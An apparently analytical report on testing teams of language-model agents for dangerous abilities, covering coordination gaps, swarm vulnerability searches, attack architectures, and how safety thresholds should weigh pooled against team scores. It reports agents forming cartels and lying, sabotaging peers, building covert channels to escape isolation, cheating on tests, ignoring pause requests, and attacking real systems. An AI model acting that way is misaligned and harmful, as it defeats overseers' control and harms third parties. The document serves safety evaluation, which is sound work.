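### Which gaps shrink with stronger models

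The gap with unfamiliar partners has shrunk the most, at least for models that can write and test a program before they play. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, stronger models wrote programs that worked better with unfamiliar partners. But when the researchers asked for programs that would score as high as possible with copies of themselves, stronger models' programs had a larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners, because these models were better at exploiting private conventions. Whether greater ability narrows the gap therefore depends on the model's instructions.

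In Hayler and colleagues' Cat and Dog game, however, greater ability didn't reliably help, and more reasoning made some models more confident in a code their partner didn't share. The agents had no chance to practise and revise their play. In one version of the experiment, models wrote programs in a single attempt, and these programs often relied on alphabetical order. That rule can fail if the partners read the game in different languages, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, whereas "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

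For hidden-profile tasks, the gap can grow as models improve, because solo ability may rise faster than the ability to share information. Among the Qwen3 models Babu and colleagues tested, the smallest scored 18.5% in a turn-taking discussion and 35.9% with all the facts, a gap of 17 points. The largest scored 28.2% and 82.6%, a gap of 54 points. In the original HiddenBench experiments, GPT-5 variants did little better in groups than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Mythos 5's score of 85% shows that a strong enough model can close most of the gap without a special discussion format, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

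The game-building swarms got better at merging their changes with each generation, but only Sonnet 5 did so while sharing much code. Conformity is harder to train away, because copies with the same context tend to make the same choice however capable they are. Giving them different information, instructions or underlying models may help more.

Better models can make fewer mistakes in choosing what to send and using what they receive, but they can't recover facts that a message format has removed.

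## Team tests of dangerous abilities

A 2025 literature search found 32 evaluations of teams of language-model agents. Twenty-six measured failures to coordinate, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way. About half covered conflict between agents with different goals (an evaluation could fall into several groups). Only five measured collusion, where agents cooperate when they shouldn't, and all five used party games. Three used Avalon or Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to the same side, and two used word-guessing games such as Decrypto.

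Few of the papers had much to do with the dangers that AI developers test for. Three measured persuasion, one measured the ability to operate autonomously, and one measured AI research. None covered cyberattacks or weapons. The search began with 500 Google Scholar results. OpenAI's o1 model cut these to 85, which one person then reviewed, so the search probably missed some papers.

Party games reveal little about real collusion, because the rules call for deception and the secrets are simple. A more realistic test would give two agents a safety research project and a secret goal of misreporting the result, then check whether they could convince a neutral judge.

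### Collusion and conflict outside party games

By the summer of 2026, researchers had seen agents collude in business simulations. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the competing sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, although each had instructions to maximise its own profit.

In Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing vending machine businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to make models resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training. The test therefore mainly shows what a model is inclined to do, since a model that has stopped forming cartels may still be able to form them.

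Anthropic also studied conflict by telling three copies of a model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies couldn't all succeed, and at first none knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon began to sabotage each other. The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or didn't end.

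### Influence campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents. Ten were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles based on real accounts from the 2020 US election. The researchers ran three versions, which differed in what the operators knew and could discuss:

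- they knew the goal, but not who else was working towards it;
- they also knew who their teammates were;
- they also held a private discussion every five rounds, in which they reviewed their results and proposed tactics, and a separate agent turned the most common proposals into a plan.

Coordination increased with each version, as the operators interacted more with each other, wrote more similar posts and shared more of the same content. But knowing who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as the private discussions did, so a tester who blocked those discussions would have reduced coordination only slightly. This is probably because the task has an obvious joint plan, which is to share whatever your teammates post. Agents that need an arbitrary code, as in the Cat and Dog game, have no such obvious plan.

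The researchers ran each version only three times, and the audience consisted of language models. The results are therefore better evidence about coordination than about influence on people.

The influence-campaign test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has one model run many fake accounts over several simulated weeks. This is in effect a pooled-information test, since one agent has all the information and takes every action. A version of Opus 5 without safeguards had median scores of 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in the two scenarios, but Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign.

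The September results, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, were harder to interpret. Mythos 5.1 scored in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. The company called this inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and its targets were simulated. Neither result shows whether ten separate agents would do better or worse than one.

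### 266 flaws against 21

Searching software for security flaws is closer to a real attack. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects as a coordinating swarm. The agents got the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

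The swarm found 12.7 times as many flaws, but it also had a larger budget and could search wherever it liked. Dividing by tokens gives

266/27 ≈ 9.9 and 21/6.5 ≈ 3.2 flaws per million tokens,

which still makes the swarm look three times as efficient. However, about half of its flaws lay outside the core directories, where the independent agents had instructions to look. Counting only the core directories leaves about 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens. The total ratio is then the product of three factors:

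| Difference between swarm and independent agents | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger budget | 4.2 |
| Flaws found outside the core directories | 2.0 |
| Everything else, including coordination | 1.5 |
| All together (before rounding) | 12.7 |

The last factor could be chance. If flaws turn up independently, a count of 21 has a 95% interval of about 13 to 32, or 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. The swarm's rate in the core directories is at the edge of that range, so Anthropic reasonably called the two methods comparable.

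But this calculation may understate the swarm's efficiency, because it divides the core flaws by all 27 million tokens, including those spent on other directories. If half the tokens went elsewhere, the swarm's rate in the core directories was 133/13.5, which is again 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The experiment is therefore consistent with coordination adding almost nothing or tripling the agents' efficiency.

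It's also unclear how much of the benefit of searching freely came from coordination. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the forum may have helped them find out where to look. But an agent working alone could also have searched outside the core directories if its instructions had allowed it.

The budget factor assumes that the independent agents would have kept finding flaws at the same rate with four times the tokens. They might have run out of flaws to find, but the overlap between the two searches suggests otherwise. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here, the swarm found only 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core directories, there are about

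133 × 21/12 ≈ 233

of them, and the independent agents had found less than a tenth. The true number is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one method to find tend to be easy for the other.

The choice of model mattered a great deal as well. A swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

To separate freedom to search from coordination, a tester needs four versions of the experiment:

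| | No communication | Shared forum |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned directories | Anthropic's independent agents | not run |
| Free choice of where to search | not run | Anthropic's swarm |

All four versions should use the same model, tools, code, rule for accepting a flaw, and total number of tokens, including those spent on forum posts and reviews. The difference between the columns then measures the value of the forum, and the difference between the rows measures the value of free choice. The forum might help only when agents can choose where to search, and a tester needs all four versions to find that out. Each version also needs several runs.

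The tester should count each flaw only once, even if several agents find it, because avoiding duplicate work is one benefit of coordination. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, so independent agents that can choose which files to search might all search the same few.

Comparing the versions at several budgets also helps. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for single security agents by counting a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent spent no more than that. A tester can plot the same curve of challenges solved against budget for a team by adding up its members' spending.

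A larger token budget alone can greatly improve performance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A team with ten times the tokens of the single agent it is compared with could therefore perform much better even if teamwork didn't help.

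### Five ways to organise an attack

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) came closer to a clean comparison. David and Gervais built 20 small programs, each with one deliberate flaw, and ran five arrangements of agents on them, using three models. In half of the 600 runs, the agents could read the source code. The prompts, tools and limits on each run were the same throughout. A run counted as a success only if the agents identified the right type of flaw and proved it was real.

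The table gives the success rates, along with the cost per run, which follows from the published cost per success.

| Arrangement | What it does | Success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Tests its list of suspected flaws in order | 50.8% | $0.03 |
| Three separate copies | Each works alone, and the best result counts | 64.2% | $0.09 |
| Three voters | Each votes for one suspected flaw, and the team tests the top one or two | 45.8% | $0.10 |
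| Lead agent | A planner picks one suspected flaw for a specialist to test | 36.7% | $0.04 |
| Two branches | The team tests the planner's first choice and one alternative | 51.7% | $0.08 |

The best "team" was three copies of the agent working without coordination. This is equivalent to running the single agent three times and keeping the best result, and it costs about three times as much as one run. The 13-point gain therefore came from the extra attempts. If the attempts were independent and every program equally hard, three of them would succeed 1 − 0.492³ ≈ 88% of the time. The actual rate was much lower, presumably because some programs were too hard for every copy.

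The voters spent about as much as the separate copies but did worse than one agent, probably because each voter keeps only its top suspicion and the team then tests at most two, while the single agent works through its whole list. The lead agent's team tests only one suspicion and did worst. These results reflect how many suspicions each arrangement tests more than how well agents communicate, since the agents never exchanged evidence as they worked.

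The separate copies had a clearer advantage when the agents couldn't see the source code. They beat the single agent by 20 points in those runs (95% interval 8 to 33), compared with 7 points (0 to 15) when the code was visible.

The programs were small, nobody was defending them, and a single agent could exploit each flaw. The test therefore could not have shown whether a team was good at attacking from several directions at once. Anthropic's flaw search has the same limitation.

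### Team tests in system cards

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, rarely include team tests. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only team tests in system cards, apart from Vending Bench Arena, were in the card for Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with two harnesses, one for a team of peers and one for a lead agent with subagents. The team has five or ten peers, which all see the full task description and have the same tools. One peer coordinates the work and submits the answer. In the other harness, the lead agent can start any number of subagents, which keep working in the background and can message each other. The subagents see only the lead's instructions, not the original task.

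The first test was BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for information that is hard to find. The team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, reducing the failure rate by about a third. A team of five worked 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens, and doubling the team raised that only to 5.9 times. The cost rose with the number of agents.

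In the second test, ProgramBench, agents must rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, without the internet or tools that would recover the code. Five peers reached an average score of 0.6 (60% of hidden tests passed) 2.2 times as fast as one agent. The lead with subagents had a smaller speedup but the highest final score. Both kinds of team were faster because their members worked in parallel, but they used more tokens than one agent to reach the same score.

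Anthropic calculated these speeds by converting each agent's tokens into time at a fixed rate, adding the time its tools took, and using the total for the slowest agent. For the September card, Anthropic added a rule that when an agent interacts with a teammate whose running total is higher, the agent's own total rises to match. Without such a rule, two agents that work for ten minutes each, one after the other, could count as taking ten minutes in total. Under the new rule, five Fable 5.1 agents reached a score of 0.6 twice as fast as one.

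Anthropic ran the Opus 5 team tests on a pre-release version without its safety filters, and advises readers to use the scores only to compare harnesses. More importantly, the two tests measure ordinary skills, namely searching the web and rebuilding programs. Neither test has a harmful goal or an opponent, and all the peers see the same task description. A late teammate slows the team down in these tests, but would make it lose the two-door game.

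The gain in speed could still matter for an attack. At 2.2 times the speed, ten hours of work takes about four and a half, which might let the attackers finish before the defenders notice. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks than in the flaw search, both because of this speed and because one agent can tell another what to look for. But the 2.2 figure comes from rebuilding programs, and an attack might be harder to divide among agents.

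### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Real incidents are also evidence of what teams can do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the group split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. A tester who only checks whether a model refuses individual requests could therefore miss that it would help with the whole attack.

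In two incidents disclosed in July and August 2026, AI agents worked as a team although nobody had set them up to. The first began while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave each other messages. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and pooled computing power across separate tests.

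*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that over one week in July, about 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat on their tests, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI concludes that this cooperation amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group of 1,200 isolated agents with the same budget, so, as with the flaw search, it is unclear how much cooperation contributed to the result.

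The agents also coordinated badly at times. Some blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Many already had the answers to their tasks but kept working for days because they believed the scoring program would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They got this idea from the test's public documentation and spread it on the message board, but OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra work did not improve their scores.

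The second incident happened at the UK institute. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. The investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

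### When runs are not independent

Testers usually treat each run as a separate trial. If agents in different runs can communicate, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Suppose a tester does n runs in groups of m, that runs in the same group have a correlation of ρ, and that different groups can't influence each other. The results are then worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent runs. With 100 runs in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 18. For a team that succeeds in 60 of the 100 runs, the 95% interval widens from 0.50–0.69 to roughly 0.38–0.79. If all the runs share one channel, doing more of them hardly helps. With the same correlation, even a million runs would be worth only two independent ones.

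The success rate itself can also be misleading. Suppose an agent working alone solves a task 1% of the time, and a tester does 100 runs one after another. As soon as one agent succeeds, it leaves the solution where all the later ones can find it. The expected number of successes is

100 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

The tester would report a success rate of about 37%, which is far too high for an agent working alone and too low for the group, which has a 63% chance of solving the task at least once.

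Shared channels can also distort comparisons between models, because a weaker model may score well by using what a stronger one left behind. In the OpenAI incident, an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but OpenAI found that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated part of it.

This problem is likely to be worst on the hardest tasks, since stuck agents have the most reason to look for help. The main test in the OpenAI incident had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. In a dangerous-capability test, a first success on such a task may change the verdict, so testers need to know whether the agent had help.

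Some of the pressure to seek help comes from the tests. In several of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. AISI now plans to check that tasks are solvable as intended, restrict internet access and monitor runs as they happen. Testers could also give agents an explicit option to report that a task seems impossible.

Clearing shared systems between runs is sensible but may not be enough. OpenAI's security team wiped the agents' first message board in early July without realising its significance, and the agents had built another by 8 July.

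Testers can also look directly for contact between runs. An easy way is to put a different random string in each run's files and search for it in the logs of all the others. If a string appears in another run's logs, the tester should analyse the connected runs as one run of a larger team. Agents can pass on an idea without copying any text, so finding no strings doesn't prove that the runs were separate. Testers can also randomise the order of the runs and check whether later ones succeed more often, which they shouldn't if every agent starts from scratch.

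## Which estimate a safety decision should use

When a developer tests an agent team, the pooled-information score, from a single agent with all the facts, can be very different from the real team's score. If only one score is above the level at which the developer has promised to act, the developer has to decide which to use.

Suppose the task is to break into a test network, and the threshold is a success rate of 0.5 per attempt. The single agent succeeds in 95 of 100 runs, and the team succeeds in 35 of 100. The 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are 0.89–0.98 and 0.26–0.45, so sampling error is unlikely to explain why the rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

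The team's score shows that the agents break in about a third of the time with this harness, these prompts and this defender. It justifies releasing the model without new safeguards only if attackers are unlikely to organise the agents better than the testers did. The pooled score shows that the model can carry out the attack once all the facts are in one place. That is reason enough to treat the model as possibly dangerous, although it doesn't show that anybody can yet build a team that succeeds.

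The threshold also has to specify the number of attempts. With two independent attempts, the real team gets in at least once with probability 1 − 0.65² ≈ 0.58, which is above 0.5.

### The case for assuming perfect coordination

Missing a dangerous ability usually costs more than raising a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an attacker could get the team above the threshold. Let M be the cost of leaving a dangerous team without safeguards, and F the cost of adding safeguards that nobody needed. If the safeguards work, adding them has the lower expected cost when

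pM > (1 − p)F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards whenever p is above 5%. A team that scored 0.35 in the testers' harness may well have more than a 5% chance of reaching 0.5 in a better harness.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its controls while it gathered more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have meant more than three weeks of weaker controls on a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. This is a single case, though, and OpenAI's suspicion came from tests of the model and expert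 assessments, not from an assumption about teamwork.

Incomplete elicitation is another reason for caution. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the company still treats the result as a lower bound. If a model may be underperforming in tests, testers must work around that or use a "conservative upper bound". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives a similar reason for conservatism: other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than the company puts into assessing the risk. Teams of agents give those people more to improve, such as roles and rules for discussion. On HiddenBench, a better discussion format closed much of the gap without any change to the model.

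Coordination may also improve after the decision, because harnesses improve while a released model stays the same, and a newer model can organise older ones, much as o3's opening messages helped weaker models in the maze experiment. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it can't withdraw the model when this happens. Later models' own abilities are a weak reason to give this model a higher score, since the developer can test each new model when it arrives.

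Safeguards take time to build, so Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

### What the assumption costs

Even necessary safeguards can delay work and use a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident and the first evidence about Astra, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Many research workloads stopped until engineers could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work, but that work also needed the new environments.

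A false alarm that triggers measures like these uses staff and computing power that a more dangerous model may need. Suppose ten models have pooled scores above 0.9, but only two have teams that could carry out the attack. If a developer can properly protect only three models, the pooled scores are little help in choosing which three.

The developer may be right to hold back the other seven if a miss would do enough harm, but the formula above depends on p, and a pooled score of 0.95 isn't an estimate of p. A developer that always acts on the pooled score is in effect setting p to 1. If testers have tried many harnesses and put p at 2%, safeguards aren't justified in the earlier example, however well a single agent does with all the facts.

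Assuming perfect coordination also adds a safety margin whose size nobody has chosen. The margin is 60 percentage points in the network example and could be close to zero on another task. Anthropic used to require a fixed sixfold buffer but dropped it in October 2024. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer between a model and a threshold should be. In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on preset tests because they could miss new risks or be too conservative.

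Pooled scores can also rank models wrongly. In Anthropic's experiment with groups choosing between two options, the pooled scores were nearly perfect and barely distinguished the models, although the groups' own scores varied widely.

However, a ranking by team scores may not last. Suppose the model in the network example has a rival with a pooled score of 0.70 and a team score of 0.60. The rival is more dangerous today. If attackers find a way to close a fraction f of each model's gap, the scores become

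0.35 + 0.60f and 0.60 + 0.10f.

These are equal when f is one half. If attackers close more than half of the gap, the first model is more dangerous, so ranking the models requires guessing how much harnesses will improve.

The pooled score is least useful for choosing safeguards that limit communication. In the two-door game where only one agent sees the guard, blocking every message lowers the pair's success rate to 50% but leaves the pooled score at 1. OpenAI's framework includes a similar protection against misaligned models, which is to design the system so that the model has no output channel through which it could do harm.

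Blocking messages between agents only works where the developer controls the harness, because criminals who run their own harness can relay the messages. The agents may also find another channel, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. A developer that wants to rely on such a limit has to test a real team with it in place and give the agents a chance to get around it.

### What reporting both scores adds

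The table shows four invented models, all with a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Pooled score | Team score | What the two scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.35 | Poor coordination is holding the team back |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | The team already coordinates well enough to be dangerous |
| C | 0.40 | 0.35 | The agents struggle even with all the facts |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | The team benefits from having more agents to do the work |

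Evaluators need the team score to distinguish A from B and the pooled score to distinguish A from C. Limiting messages might keep A's team weak, but it would have little effect on C's team, which gains little from pooling its facts.

For model A, the two scores also show how much room for error there is. The team would reach the threshold by closing

(0.50 − 0.35) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 1/4

of the gap. That is a small improvement by the standards of the HiddenBench result, so A's developer shouldn't count on bad teamwork to keep the model safe.

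A developer that gets a high pooled score can reasonably add temporary safeguards, try hard to improve the team, and then base its longer-term decision on the improved team's score. If better prompts and a better harness raise that score from 0.35 to 0.70, the safeguards should stay. If the score has only reached 0.38 after a search as thorough as a capable attacker could manage, p is much lower than the pooled score suggested. Anthropic uses a similar standard for elicitation, which should match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries.

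The choice of estimate matters less when the safeguards already exist. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it may spend less effort deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the protections required at that threshold are already in place. It treats Opus 5 "conservatively" as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and applies the corresponding protections.

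Two estimates can seem to conflict unless the developer labels them clearly. In November 2026, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the company's threshold for automated AI research. A day later, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A report on an agent team likewise has to separate what the team did from what a better-coordinated team might do.

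### When the single agent is not an upper bound

Model D's team beat the agent that had all the facts, which couldn't happen if that agent were an ideal planner. But a single copy of a language model has limited context and time, and its harness may let it take only one action at a time. If an attack requires two actions in the same second, such an agent can fail even with a perfect plan.

D's scores could come from a task in which a flaw is equally likely to be in any of 40 directories. Each agent has four hours, takes 15 minutes to search a directory, and always notices the flaw if it is there. One agent can search 16 directories, so it succeeds with probability 16/40 = 0.4. Pooling the team's knowledge doesn't help, because no agent knows where the flaw is. Five agents have time for 80 searches in total. Even if they lose 60% of that time to messages and duplicate work, they cover 32 directories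 and succeed with probability 32/40 = 0.8.

This task is limited by labour, because success depends on doing enough work before the deadline. The two-door game is limited by information, since agent b has to learn which door to take, and adding helpers who can't see the guard would not give it that fact.

Testers can find which limit matters by changing one thing at a time. In the directory example, giving the single agent five times as long would raise its score from 0.4 to 1, which shows that labour was the limit. If the team's score rises when every member gets all the facts and the budget stays the same, missing information was at least part of the problem. An attack may involve both limits. Anderson observes that independent agents can find a flaw within one piece of code, but that coordination may make a group much better at chaining several flaws together.

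Work rarely divides perfectly. If a share s of it has to happen in sequence, N equally fast agents finish it at most

1 / [s + (1 − s)/N]

times as fast as one agent. With s = 1/3, five agents can be about 2.1 times as fast, close to the 2.2 that Anthropic measured when five Opus 5 agents rebuilt programs. No number of agents could be more than three times as fast.

A single agent can also waste the time it has. Anthropic had models plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000 and a target of 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 was run twice, at different effort settings. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run. In the other, it delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. It had got stuck checking its own work. Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests. A teammate might have noticed the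 lack of progress, but the experiment didn't include one.

To estimate what good coordination could achieve, testers should try several arrangements and take the best score. They could give one agent all the facts and the whole team's budget, give every team member all the facts, and run the best ordinary team they can build. Anthropic similarly runs its automated biology tests on several training snapshots of a single model and on a version without safeguards, then reports the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability.

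The highest score isn't a true upper bound, because an untried arrangement might do better. Model checking can provide a true bound, but only for games small enough to describe completely.

### Agent teams in company policies and the EU code

The major developers' policies leave most of these choices to their testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose July version was still current in December 2026, sets thresholds for "AI systems", a term broad enough to include teams. One threshold covers users with basic technical training, and another covers a well-resourced group of users with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs. The policy doesn't specify how many agents these users may run or how the agents may communicate.

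The policy's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to setting a budget. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Replacing an entire staff would almost certainly take many copies working together, so the threshold concerns a team even though the policy doesn't mention one. The real team's efficiency matters because it affects the cost. If an agent could do a researcher's work for a tenth of the researcher's cost, teamwork could make the work up to 50 times more expensive before it exceeded the limit.

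The other way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. An observed doubling would already reflect how well the agents coordinated, so nobody would have to assume perfect coordination.

Anthropic states in the Opus 5 system card that its risk assessment "begins with capability evaluations of individual models". These could include team tests, since testers can run many copies of one model, but Anthropic reports its team results in the chapter on general capabilities, separately from the evaluations against the policy's thresholds. Anderson warns that a group may have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. If so, finding each agent safe on its own doesn't show that the team is safe.

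OpenAI's framework covers any "agentic system" that substantially advances the frontier, including systems the company uses only internally. Its capability thresholds don't specify a number of agents, message rules or a token budget, but the Critical threshold for self-improvement does include a time. AI reaches it if, for several months, it produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in.

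Google DeepMind sets its levels for "models or systems". Its testers try to use suitable harnesses and enough computing power to assess the systems that people will probably build with a model. This comes close to estimating what a real attacker's team could do, but the description of the tests doesn't specify that team's size or budget. The company makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect others to put significantly more effort into this than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer has less need to assume perfect coordination when its own teams are the best available.

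The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models, not to AI systems. But the Code's signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the software that others may build a model into, and the computing power available when it runs. Developers already offer harnesses for agent teams, so teams are foreseeable for many models. This principle gives providers a reason to test teams, but it doesn't specify how large the teams should be.

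Guidance for organisations that use agents is more explicit about teams. Singapore AISI makes "Multi-Agent Stability" one of three principles for testing and deployment in its companion report on agentic risk. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that safe agents don't necessarily form a safe group. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence and increasing the agents' exposure to real consequences in stages. The paper is mainly concerned with agents that fail at legitimate work. An organisation that relies on such a team should plan for poor coordination, but the target of an attack has to assume that the agents will work together well.

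A threshold could specify the team directly. For example, a developer might promise to act if an attacker running up to 20 copies of the model, for at most $10,000, could break into a specified network in at least half of all attempts. The copies could send each other any messages, and the defender would have practised against the team. Testers would then try to build the best team within those limits, and a high pooled score would be a reason to keep looking for a better team.
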